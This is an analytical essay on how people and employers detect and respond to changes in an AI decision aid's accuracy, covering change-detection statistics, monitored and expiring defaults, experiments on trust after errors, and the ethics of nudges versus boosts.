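The usual way to run such a check is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which adds up the logarithms of the factors and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this works because each outcome, on average, lowers the total before the change and raises it afterwards. The resets keep years of good results from hiding a recent fall.

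A dispatcher who keeps an average of everything she has seen will notice much later. After feedback on 200 deliveries, the updating rule from earlier puts her estimate of the aid's accuracy at 84%. If its accuracy then falls to 60%, she will need another 295 outcomes before her estimate drops below her own accuracy of 70%. If she sees the outcome of one delivery in eight, that takes about 2,360 deliveries. The feedback she used to learn how good the aid was also makes her slow to learn that it has changed. A track-record display that covers only recent deliveries would reflect the change sooner but vary more by chance.

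Detecting a change faster means accepting more false alarms. Even with a 100-to-1 bar, a monitor that never stops has many chances to raise one. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which such a bar guarantees only that false alarms come at least 100 outcomes apart on average. Fifty dispatchers who each handle 40 deliveries a day learn 250 outcomes a day between them, so there could be more than two false alarms daily.

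Raising the bar to a million to one makes false alarms at least a million outcomes apart on average, or about 4,000 working days. Detecting the fall to 60% then takes about 75 outcomes, up from 25, but that is still only 12 deliveries per dispatcher. A dispatcher working alone would need 600 deliveries, or 15 working days, to meet the same bar, so she has to accept either more false alarms or a longer delay than the group. If a false alarm made her follow the good aid in only 10% of disagreements, her accuracy would fall from 83.5% to 71.5% until she realised her mistake.

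### Monitoring the aid centrally

The next table shows each dispatcher's accuracy over the 1,000 deliveries after the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, using the 100-to-1 bar. Anyone who detects the fall is assumed to follow the aid in only 10% of disagreements from then on.

| After the fall | Deliveries before reliance changes | Accuracy over 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Default that nobody monitors, or a taught fact | Never changes | 61% |
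| No intervention (40% reliance throughout) | Never changes | 66% |
| 90% reliance at first, then the dispatcher detects the fall alone | 200 | about 67% |
| Default that the employer resets using pooled outcomes | 4 | about 69% |

A monitored default can adapt fastest when the tool changes, although defaults are usually cited as interventions that do not adapt. Whoever watches the outcomes can change the default for every user at once.

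If the employer only switched preselection off, reliance would return to 40% and accuracy to about 66%, short of the 69% and slightly below that of the dispatcher who checks for herself. To bring reliance down to 10%, the employer would also have to hide the advice or persuade the dispatchers that it is now worse than their own judgment.

A monitor that tracks only overall accuracy can miss a serious failure in one group of cases. If the aid's accuracy falls from 85% to 60% on deliveries from a new warehouse, which handles a tenth of the total, its overall accuracy falls only to 82.5%. Detecting that overall drop would take about 1,960 outcomes. A separate monitor for the new warehouse would need only 25 outcomes from that warehouse, which arrive within about 250 outcomes overall. But the firm has to think of the group in advance, and each additional monitor adds false alarms.

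Many workplaces have too few outcomes to monitor. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release, and note that the true diagnosis is often late, expensive or missing. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried to monitor AI tools without the true diagnosis in a simulation at two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. Their software tracked the quality of chest X-rays, how often two AI tools reported each finding, and how often readers accepted the tools' results.

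Luis and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that acceptance at one trust rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten reading sessions. Without the true diagnoses, they could not tell whether the readers had learned that the tools were good or had stopped checking them. They also lost two of the three signals at that trust because the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days and they did not extract the data in time.

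Agreement is more informative if people answer before they see the advice. The dispatcher's own answer matches the aid's on 64% of deliveries when the aid is 85% accurate, and on 54% when it is 60% accurate. Since the firm can observe agreement on every delivery, it could detect this drop after about 220 deliveries at the 100-to-1 bar, almost as soon as a dispatcher who learns one outcome in eight could detect the aid's decline. The firm would still have to find out whether the aid or the dispatchers had got worse.

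Preselection removes this signal because dispatchers see the aid's answer first. As at the triage clinic, the firm could have dispatchers decide before seeing the aid's answer on a random sample, here one delivery in twenty. Fifty dispatchers would then reveal the fall after about 88 deliveries each, or a little over two days' work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar ongoing check for AI systems that report normal X-rays on their own, with radiologists reading a random sample.

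Central monitors can also miss problems that users notice. While Claude Code's lower default was in force, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. It later added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool's code worse. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it struggled to tell the early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It credits users who sent specific examples with helping it find the faults. Broader tests later showed that the instruction to keep answers short lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users cancelled their subscriptions in the meantime.

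Such failures may be common. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning no monitor had flagged them. Public incidents are not a representative sample, but the finding is a reason to train users to report suspicious advice even where an employer monitors the aid.

### Defaults that expire or wait for a test

Monitoring detects a fall in accuracy only after people have acted on some bad advice. When the cause is a new version of the model, an employer may be able to test that version before using it. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposes release checkpoints that block a supplier's update until it passes the customer's own tests. The delivery firm could keep 200 past deliveries with known outcomes and run every new version on them. If the old version gets 170 right and the new one gets 120, the firm should keep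 the old one or switch off preselection.

To do this, the firm must know about the update and be able to stay on the old version. If the supplier changes the model silently, the firm could use a cheap hourly check like the one by Chauvin and colleagues to decide when to rerun its test, but only if the supplier reveals the model's probabilities. The firm should also read its contract, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict outside benchmarking or could be interpreted that way.

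Old test cases can't show that an aid has become less accurate on new cases. After the firm shortens its delivery windows, the aid will still get 170 of the 200 stored deliveries right, because their outcomes were recorded under the old standard. The drop in accuracy would show only in recent outcomes.

An expiry date protects against changes that nobody thought to look for. Preselection might switch off after six months unless a named person has checked recent outcomes and renewed it. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a similar routine at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, which reviews each of its 17 in-house radiology algorithms every year. Staff also check for problems daily and weekly. Weekly counts showed that one algorithm had stopped receiving scans, and the clinic retired it because it already had an alternative. *Digital infrastructures and data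 interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends pairing such reviews with "stop rules", which set out in advance when to withdraw a tool.

An expiry date helps because it forces a check. If the person responsible forgets to check and the default lapses, the dispatchers lose 75 right answers per 1,000 deliveries if the aid is still good and gain 50 if it has gone bad, so the lapse helps only if the chance that the aid has gone bad is above 60%. The firm should schedule the check well before the expiry date so that a good default does not lapse during a busy month.

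### When the aid improves

An aid's accuracy can also rise, and then earlier distrust becomes a mistake. Suppose the supplier repairs the dispatcher's aid and its accuracy returns to 85%. A warning that the aid is only 60% accurate is then out of date, just as praise is after accuracy falls. If the dispatcher still follows the aid in only 10% of disagreements, she will be right on 71.5% of deliveries, compared with 83.5% if she followed it in 90%.

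Detecting the recovery takes about 31 outcomes at the 100-to-1 bar, slightly more than detecting the fall. A dispatcher alone needs about 250 deliveries to collect that many, while fifty dispatchers who pool their outcomes need about 5 each. If she detects the recovery alone and goes back to following the aid in 90% of disagreements, her accuracy over the next 1,000 deliveries will be about 80.5%. If her employer detects it from pooled outcomes and restores the default, and reliance recovers fully, her accuracy will be about 83%.

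A default left unchanged would benefit immediately from an improvement in the aid, because it does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the aid. If the aid's accuracy rose from 85% to 95%, the default's advantage over no intervention would grow from 7.5 to 12.5 points, even if nobody noticed the change. Leaving a default alone is therefore reasonable when the supplier keeps improving the aid, but the same inattention is harmful when an update makes the aid less accurate.

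Distrust can also keep people from seeing the evidence that would correct it. A dispatcher who has stopped opening the aid can't notice that its answers have improved, and neither can a customer who has cancelled a subscription. An employer who switches off a default should therefore keep running the aid in the background and comparing its answers with outcomes, to find out when it is worth using again.

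## Do people notice when an aid gets better or worse?

An ideal observer needs about 25 outcomes to detect that an aid's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 60%. A dispatcher also has to remember those outcomes, tell the aid's mistakes from her own, and then change a habit. Only a few experiments have changed an aid's accuracy while people were using it. They suggest that people only partly adjust when an aid gets worse, and that a short run of bad errors can leave them wary of it long after it recovers.

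### A chess aid that got worse

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, published data from 100 people who each solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI aid. Players chose a move, saw the aid's suggestion, made a final move, and learned how good it was. For some players, the aid was right 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last 10. For the others, its accuracy rose from 20% to 80% at the same point.

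Liu (2026) reanalysed these data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Players whose aid got worse made a good final move on 69.6% of puzzles 11–20, 20.8% of puzzles 21–25, and 32.8% of puzzles 26–30. Copying every suggestion would have scored about 80% before the change and 20% after it, so right after the change players did about as badly as if they had copied everything. The moves they chose before seeing a suggestion stayed about as good as they had been.

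Only part of the fall from 69.6% to 20.8% was due to overreliance, with players giving up good moves to follow the aid. The rest happened because the aid had stopped correcting their bad moves. The 12-point rise in the last five puzzles is better evidence of overreliance. The aid was no better by then, so unless those puzzles were easier, players must have been following it too much just after the change.

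Liu also reports that only 8.3% of the 48 players with a reasonable starting score recovered to 90% of that score by the end. But the good aid had helped them reach their starting score, so even a player who stopped using the aid might not have recovered that far.

With a change this large, an ideal observer would need about six outcomes to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it had happened. The players had ten, but their feedback was on the move they finally made, so those who overruled a suggestion learned how good their own move was and may not have learned whether the suggestion was better.

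Bad advice can also make people doubt themselves. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises the chess experiment and a similar one with designers. In chess, a poor aid lowered players' self-confidence, which affected whether they accepted suggestions. The designers' self-confidence fell whenever the aid's accuracy changed, even when it improved. People with less self-confidence accepted more suggestions. So when an aid gets worse, users may trust it less but still accept its advice because they also trust themselves less.

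### Wrong advice from a good aid

An aid's decline may first appear as a few wrong answers among many right ones. Liu reanalysed two studies in which people answered, saw an AI system's advice, and answered again. In both, the advice was wrong on 5 of 24 cases. One study, on art, had 244 participants without special expertise, and the other, on dermatology, had 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field.

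| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing the wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| RAIR | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Bad advice hurt the professionals less because they ignored most advice. They switched in only a tenth of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. In both studies, RAIR and RSR add up to slightly less than 1, so neither group shows any sign of selective reliance. Among the art participants, those who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the other 19 (correlation −0.42).

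For an employer, this means experienced staff who hardly use an aid are well protected if it gets worse, but they lose most of its benefit while it is good. Because they ignore most of its advice, their resistance to bad advice is not evidence that they can recognise it.

### How long distrust lasts

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when an aid fails briefly and then recovers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers and the stated confidence was the main clue. It was normally a good clue, because the simulated system, which was right 70% of the time, stated 45–85% confidence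 when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong.

For one group, the system answered questions 11–15 wrongly with 70–100% confidence, then went back to normal for the last 45 questions. After the errors, this group bet about 5 cents per question and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who never saw those five errors. Another group instead saw five right answers with very low confidence, which lowered bets and accuracy less.

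The next table comes from a further test in which the number of confidently wrong answers varied.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judgments right up to question 40 | Judgments right after question 40 | Earned from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | $1.88 |
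| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | $1.18 |

A single bad answer had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five or more bad answers, people largely relearned over time when the system was right, but their bets on it stayed low and hardly rose.

Some of this caution was reasonable, although Dhuliawala and colleagues describe it as lost trust that recovers very slowly. In normal operation, about a quarter of the system's answers had a confidence above 70%, and all of those were right. At that level of confidence, someone who had seen the five bad answers would have seen about 9 right and 5 wrong (65% right) by question 40, and about 14 right and 5 wrong by the end. Someone who counted them all would still have been wary. To bet as much as the comparison group, they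 would have had to conclude that the fault was over, and nobody had told participants that it was.

The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the system gave confidently wrong answers only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. If the dispatcher's aid fails on deliveries from a new warehouse, she may also start to ignore it on routes where it has not got worse.

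Other work suggests a faster recovery. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked people to forecast river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good. Participants learned the true level after every round.

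Right after the bad forecast, the two groups changed their use of advice by similar amounts. From the second round to the tenth, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight given to the expert's. The average weight across the whole experiment was 0.36. The 0.28 estimate comes from 76 people and is only marginally significant, although it is significant at the usual threshold when the analysis adjusts for people's initial expectations.

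In the flood experiment, the adviser made one severe error instead of five. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods, which might have shown them that the bad forecast was unusual. Everyone saw this figure, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Errors can also have too little effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. At the success rates participants had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so a 20-cent difference in value led to a 6-cent difference in bids.

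Participants had good reason to move less than the full 20 cents, since ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The tool did not change while they were using it, so this is indirect evidence about whether people notice changes. But if users respond this weakly to a clear display of failures, they could easily miss a gradual decline that nobody shows them.

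### Updates that people don't notice

When the supplier replaces the model behind an aid, the aid's errors can change without any obvious failure. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied whether people notice such updates to facial recognition software that helps them identify faces in historical photographs. They ran an online experiment, then a diary study of people using a real system. Users had trouble noticing the updates, even though the updates affected what they did and how well they did it.

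Outcome feedback is scarce in this kind of work, because the true identity of a person in an old photograph is often unknown. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that without such feedback, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them in cases where they are confident of their own answer. The dispatcher may well notice if her aid starts to fail on short city trips, where she is sure of herself, but she probably won't if it starts to fail on long rural routes, where she is guessing.

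Updating an aid can also reduce people's accuracy, even when the update makes the aid more accurate. Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2019 in experiments with online workers on a simulated assembly line, summarised in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*. A more accurate update lowered the team's performance if it conflicted with what users had learned about the aid, but people benefited from compatible updates.

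The dispatcher's mountain routes show how this can happen. Of 1,000 deliveries, 100 go over mountain roads, where the aid is right on 60 and the dispatcher is right on 80. On the other 900, the aid is right on 790. She has learned to overrule it in the mountains and follow it elsewhere, so she gets 870 right. After an update, the aid is right on 95 of the mountain deliveries and 770 of the rest.

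| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 850 | 865 |
| Dispatcher who overrules the aid only on mountain routes | 870 | 850 |
| Dispatcher who always follows the aid | 850 | 865 |

The updated aid gets 15 more deliveries right per 1,000, but the dispatcher gets 20 fewer right if she keeps her old rule. She can recover 15 of those by following the aid everywhere. She still loses the other 5 unless she finds a new weakness to correct, because the aid improved in the one place where she used to be better and got worse where she relied on it. An employer who tests a new version only for overall accuracy would approve this update.

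### Judging an update from a demonstration

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell a good update from a bad one when they see the old and new versions side by side. Their 280 participants trained a software agent that moved around a grid, collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected its moves, and the system offered an updated version that fitted their corrections. The experimenters warned participants that updates could make the agent worse.

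Participants watched the old and updated versions of an agent play on one grid, then chose which to keep. One group watched the grid on which they had just given corrections, and another watched the grid on which the two versions' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse across all 18 test grids, the first group chose the better version 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%. The familiar grid was misleading because it showed that the corrections had worked there but gave little evidence about the other grids. Solomon and colleagues also think that people tend to assume that updates are improvements.

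They cite a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. That paper is hard to trace, so the 42.0% figure is better evidence.

A delivery firm could use the same method when it tests a new version on past deliveries with known outcomes. It could show dispatchers the deliveries on which the two versions disagree most, and which version was right, instead of the routes that prompted the update. Choosing these examples requires known outcomes, and a firm that has them could simply reject a bad update instead. The demonstration would help most when the update is better overall but worse on some routes, because dispatchers then need to know which advice to stop following.

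### Do notices, warnings and lessons help?

Telling users that something has changed is the easiest response to drift. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, one group received only a text notice after each update. This group could not refuse the updates, so its results do not show whether a notice improves judgment. Solomon and colleagues cite a finding by Pareek and colleagues (2024) that announcing an update can help repair trust after a failure. That is useful if the update fixed the fault, but if the announcement alone restores trust, it would do so just as well when the fault remained.

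An update can also change the explanations that accompany an aid's advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that such changes did not affect how often people adopted the advice, but could affect how much they said they trusted the model and how accurate they thought it was. A firm that surveys its staff after an update could therefore record a change in trust even though staff rely on the aid as much as before.

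Warnings about an aid's confidence can lower trust too broadly. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants got support that helped them see when an AI system's stated confidence did not match its accuracy. They trusted the confidence scores less than people without the support did, by 0.74 rating points when the system was overconfident and 0.65 when it was underconfident. They also trusted the underconfident system's predictions less. But an underconfident system is right more often than its scores suggest, so understanding the problem should have raised their trust in its predictions, if anything. They seem to have learned that something was wrong with the system but not whether its confidence scores were too high or too low.

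An aid could also respond to changes in the user's trust. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), people worked through 30 cases, learned the right answer after each one, and reported their trust in an AI system. Doctors rejected 68% of the system's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Giving people reasons for the advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

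This method worked with a system whose general accuracy stayed the same, so very low trust was usually a mistake. If the dispatcher's trust falls because her aid has got worse, an explanation supporting its advice could lead her to follow it again. The method would need monitoring that detects a decline before the explanations appear. It also relies on people reporting their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone.

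Earlier training has had mixed results. Liu reanalysed the logic tutorial that aimed to correct overconfidence, looking only at questions the AI got wrong. On these questions, the tutorial lowered the accuracy of people's final answers by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0. People who had misjudged their own scores judged them better afterwards, with an average error of 1.14 questions instead of 1.67, but luck may explain part of this improvement and of the tutorial's other results.

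A lesson about the aid's own limits looks more useful. In work by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, the brief lesson on unfamiliar data led people to rely less on wrong advice. They studied reliance when the cases change in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) and lessons in machine learning in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). This is the closest any training study comes to testing a boost against drift. However, the lesson told people what kind of change to look for, and users get no such hint when a supplier replaces a model without telling them.

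### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given some people a default and others training, and then changed the aid's accuracy to see which group adjusted. The chess players had neither a default nor training. The people who abandoned a default in the experiments by Roth and colleagues had no decision aid, and they were reacting to results that had been disappointing from the start. The students who learned to distrust a consistently wrong chatbot had feedback but no default, and the chatbot never improved.

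An experiment to fill this gap could use past deliveries with known outcomes. Participants would predict whether each of 240 deliveries arrived on time, with an aid that is right 85% of the time on the first 80, 60% on the next 80, and 85% on the last 80. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- no intervention
- the aid's answer preselected throughout
- the aid's answer preselected until the group's pooled outcomes reveal a fall, then switched off until they reveal a recovery
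- a lesson, before the first delivery, in keeping a tally of who was right in recent disagreements with the aid

Half of each group would learn the outcome of every delivery, and the other half would learn the outcome of one in eight, as the dispatcher does. With full feedback, participants would see more than three times as many outcomes in the middle 80 deliveries as an ideal observer needs to detect the fall. With partial feedback they would see only ten, so even well-trained participants should struggle, and pooled monitoring should have its greatest advantage.

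The researchers would also need participants whose aid stays at 85% throughout, to separate a response to the change from boredom or practice. At deliveries 81 and 161, they could show a random half of all participants, including some whose aid had not changed, a notice that the aid had been updated. If the notice shifted reliance among those whose aid had not changed, those participants would be reacting to the notice and not to the aid's performance.

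To measure RAIR and RSR, the researchers could have participants answer before seeing the advice on a random quarter of deliveries. That would give only seven to nine disagreements per person in each stretch of 80, so they would have to compare rates for whole groups. On the other deliveries, they could compare the accuracy of final answers.

The experiment would not have to be very large. By the dispatcher's arithmetic, accuracy after the fall would be 61% with an unmonitored default and 66% with no intervention. If participants' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 points, 35 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point gap over 80 deliveries. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 215 people in each group. For comparison, the two chess groups had about 50 players each.

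The last 80 deliveries matter as much as the middle 80. If trained participants cut their reliance quickly after the fall and did not restore it after the recovery, as happened with bets in the work by Dhuliawala and colleagues, their training would have protected them from a bad aid but left them relying too little on a good one again. If they restored it as soon as their recent tally improved, the training would have taught them to adjust in both directions, which no experiment has yet shown a boost can do.

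## Which ways of raising reliance respect the user's judgment?

A default that an employer resets when the aid gets worse may protect the dispatcher better than training would, but the protection comes entirely from the employer, and she need not notice it. She still officially makes each decision and answers to her manager for it, so the employer has reason to care how much her own judgment contributes, as well as how accurate she is. Advocates of boosts think this concern favours training over defaults.

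### The case for boosts

A boost needs the dispatcher's cooperation, so she knows that someone is trying to change how she works. She also decides for herself how to use what she learns.

Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving from nudging to boosting* that when an intervention keeps people uninformed, they can't take ownership of the change, so the effect may fade, provoke resistance or lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. They also argue that underestimating people does harm. In March 2020, British officials worried that the public would soon tire of COVID-19 restrictions, and the government did not order people to stay at home until 23 March. Adherence then stayed high despite the hardship. This example shows officials misjudging the public, but delaying a lockdown is not a nudge, so it is weak evidence that a preselected answer on a screen does harm.

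An employer can also be open about a default, and this need not weaken it. *Transparent by choice* reports that disclosing digital defaults increased compliance with them. Being open about a nudge is different from making it easy to refuse. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can resist a nudge even if it isn't transparent. A dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed can type over the aid's answer without knowing why the software filled it in. A default that the firm explains fully can still be hard to refuse if changing it takes three confirmation screens.

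Boosts can also restrict people's freedom. If a firm makes a training course compulsory and then questions every dispatcher who still overrules the aid, its dispatchers have less freedom than they would with a preselected answer they can change in a second.

### Does it matter whether something is a boost?

Sims and Müller doubt that calling an intervention a boost can settle whether it is acceptable. Critics claim that behavioural public policy is illiberal, and advocates of boosts reply that boosts are less vulnerable to this criticism. Sims and Müller argue, roughly, that this reply works only if knowing that an intervention is a boost is enough to infer that a government may use it. That inference is circular unless we can tell boosts from nudges without already relying on a moral judgment about them. Sims and Müller consider sorting interventions by their resemblance to standard examples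 and by their causal mechanisms, and conclude that neither method gives advocates of boosts the moral difference they need.

Comparing a display with standard examples doesn't always show whether it is a nudge or a boost. The accuracy display on the dispatcher's screen resembles a fact box, which Herzog and Hertwig class as a boost, but also a nutrition label, which Sunstein classes as a nudge. Classifying it by whether it respects her judgment would be circular, because the classification was supposed to answer that question.

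The mechanism alone also doesn't settle whether a method respects the user's judgment. A supplier could run a course that teaches dispatchers to recognise the aid's mistakes in heavy rain but leaves out its much worse mistakes in the mountains. The course would mislead them even though it built a real skill in the same way as an honest course.

This objection succeeds against the label, but not against the features that made boosts attractive. An employer can check whether dispatchers can see an intervention, whether they can easily refuse it, and whether it gives them true and complete information. Some defaults will do better on these checks than some courses. Bovens similarly argues that academics invented the labels for marketing and that a moral assessment has to look at the details of each policy. In *A reply to Luc Bovens* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025), advocates of boosting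 concede that labels can oversimplify but say that they help policymakers see which values an approach stands for.

### When better information reduces uptake

Bovens also raises a harder problem for boosts, which is that people who understand the facts may make choices the policymaker regrets. His example is an infographic about breast cancer screening that uses simple counts, as advocates of boosting recommend. Among 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three die with it. With screening, 12 women are treated and survive. Eight of them would have survived without screening, three had cancers that would never have harmed them, and one survived because of screening.

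The UK's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the infographic. Its leaflet does give the main figures in words, about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 women treated needlessly each year. Bovens suggests the NHS may have worried that the picture would put women off screening. He accepts that health officials must tell the truth, but thinks they might "boost a bit less to save a few more lives" when fuller understanding would lead to more deaths.

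Hertwig and colleagues answer that the infographic is incomplete because it leaves out false positives and their psychological and health harms. They conclude that people need more statistical skill. They also argue that nobody should leave such trade-offs to a medical industry with vested interests, or to designers who ignore how much people's preferences differ.

Adding the false positives would probably put off even more women, so the conflict Bovens describes remains, and the reply only gives a view about who should resolve it. That view is persuasive when a woman is deciding about her own body, but less so for a triage nurse or a dispatcher, whose decisions mostly affect other people. If a nurse fully understands an aid and still ignores it because she finds its alerts tiresome, the clinic has good grounds to steer her, but it doesn't follow that the clinic may mislead her about the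 aid.

Another of Bovens's arguments applies more directly to defaults. Advocates of boosting approve of self-nudging, as when a dispatcher sets her own screen to preselect the aid's answer. Bovens points out that people can equally authorise someone else to nudge them, as when they let a spouse plan healthy meals or choose an employer with a healthy meal plan. He argues that citizens do something similar when they elect a government that nudges them, as long as the nudges are transparent and easy to resist.

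An employer can therefore make a default more respectful by asking the dispatchers whether they want it. A team that looks at the aid's record and votes to preselect its answers on city routes has used its judgment once instead of on every delivery. Without such a vote the analogy is weak, since dispatchers don't elect their employer and few people choose a job for its software settings. A majority vote could also impose the default on a dispatcher who is better than the aid, so each dispatcher should be able to switch it off for herself.

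### Defaults as recommendations

The common defence that nudges are unavoidable is less convincing for a decision aid than for a cafeteria or a pension plan. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a pension plan has to do something with employees who never fill in the form. A decision aid's answer box can start empty, and the software can require the dispatcher to choose. An empty box still favours her own answer, but the employer can avoid preselecting an answer.

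Whether requiring a choice is better depends on why people stick with defaults. Goldin and Reck, in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, find that in a broad class of models a planner can't identify the best policy without knowing whether people stay with a default by preference or by mistake. Depending on which it is, the planner should tend either to minimise the number of people who depart from the default or to make everyone choose actively. It also matters whether people choose well when they choose actively. The dispatcher doesn't, so requiring her to choose leaves the decision to her but doesn't correct her errors.

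A stronger defence is that a default can give people a reason to choose it. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, found that defaults work partly because people take them as a sign of what policymakers think is best. The philosopher Neil Levy builds on this in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) to answer critics who say that nudges bypass people's reasoning. He argues that following a recommendation is a normal part of reasoning, even when the recommendation is implicit and the person doesn't consciously notice it.

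One of Levy's examples is a study in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked whether they would order a CT scan. 54% said yes. When the researchers told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan but nobody had performed it, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both versions. Levy thinks the second group had a good reason to answer differently, since another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. He also argues that tired or overloaded people are right to rely more on others' recommendations, because they are temporarily worse at judging for themselves.

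The scan results fit both explanations, because inertia would push the specialists in the same direction. An employer could separate the two by telling half the dispatchers that the box is prefilled with the aid's answer because the firm tested the aid, and the other half that the software came that way and nobody has checked it. If the default worked only as a recommendation, it should lose most of its effect in the second group.

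A default is a better reason to rely on an aid if the employer would be unlikely to set it for a poor aid. Suppose an employer tests the aid carefully, and would preselect its answers 90% of the time if the aid were better than the staff but only 10% of the time if it were not. The default is then nine times as likely when the aid is better. A dispatcher who thought there was a 50% chance that the aid was better than she is should raise that to 90% when she sees the default. If a supplier would preselect the aid's answers whether or not the aid was better, the default gives her no evidence and she should stay at 50%.

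Levy's own examples include ballot order, a default that usually carries no information because it is alphabetical or random. Candidates at the top still get a small advantage, especially among poorly informed voters. Levy says the mechanism behind this advantage is a reasoning mechanism that misfires in this case. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he proposes that a mental process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. By that standard, a habit of trusting preselected answers could count as reasoning in a firm that tests its tools, but would be hard to defend in one that leaves the settings to its suppliers.

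Other philosophers accept much of this defence but doubt that it makes nudges acceptable. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but warns that designers can use this reasoning to lead people toward the designers' own ends. For example, a dispatcher is easy to exploit if she sensibly treats a default as her firm's recommendation.

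Douglas argues in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that Levy's reasoning, and a related defence by Andreas Schmidt, would also support some interventions on people's brains without their consent. Most people would object to those, so it can't be enough that an intervention treats people as rational agents, and their consent or ability to refuse must matter too.

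### Why a policymaker might prefer not to teach

In *Nudge Versus Boost* (*Economic Journal*, 2020), Hertwig and Ryall ask what a policymaker would do if teaching people were free and always worked. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions with a bias that leads to some wrong choices. In each round, the policymaker can do nothing, nudge the person toward one option, or permanently remove the bias with a boost. After a boost, the policymaker can no longer nudge the person, because the nudges work through the bias.

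If the policymaker always wants what the person wants, boosting is never worse than nudging. But Hertwig and Ryall prove that the policymaker never boosts if the two agree in one type of situation and disagree in another, and nudges work in both. Where they agree, a nudge gets the policymaker the same result as a boost. Where they disagree, a nudge still gets the policymaker's preferred result, but a boosted person would choose something else. Boosting also rules out nudging the person later, while nudging leaves both options open.

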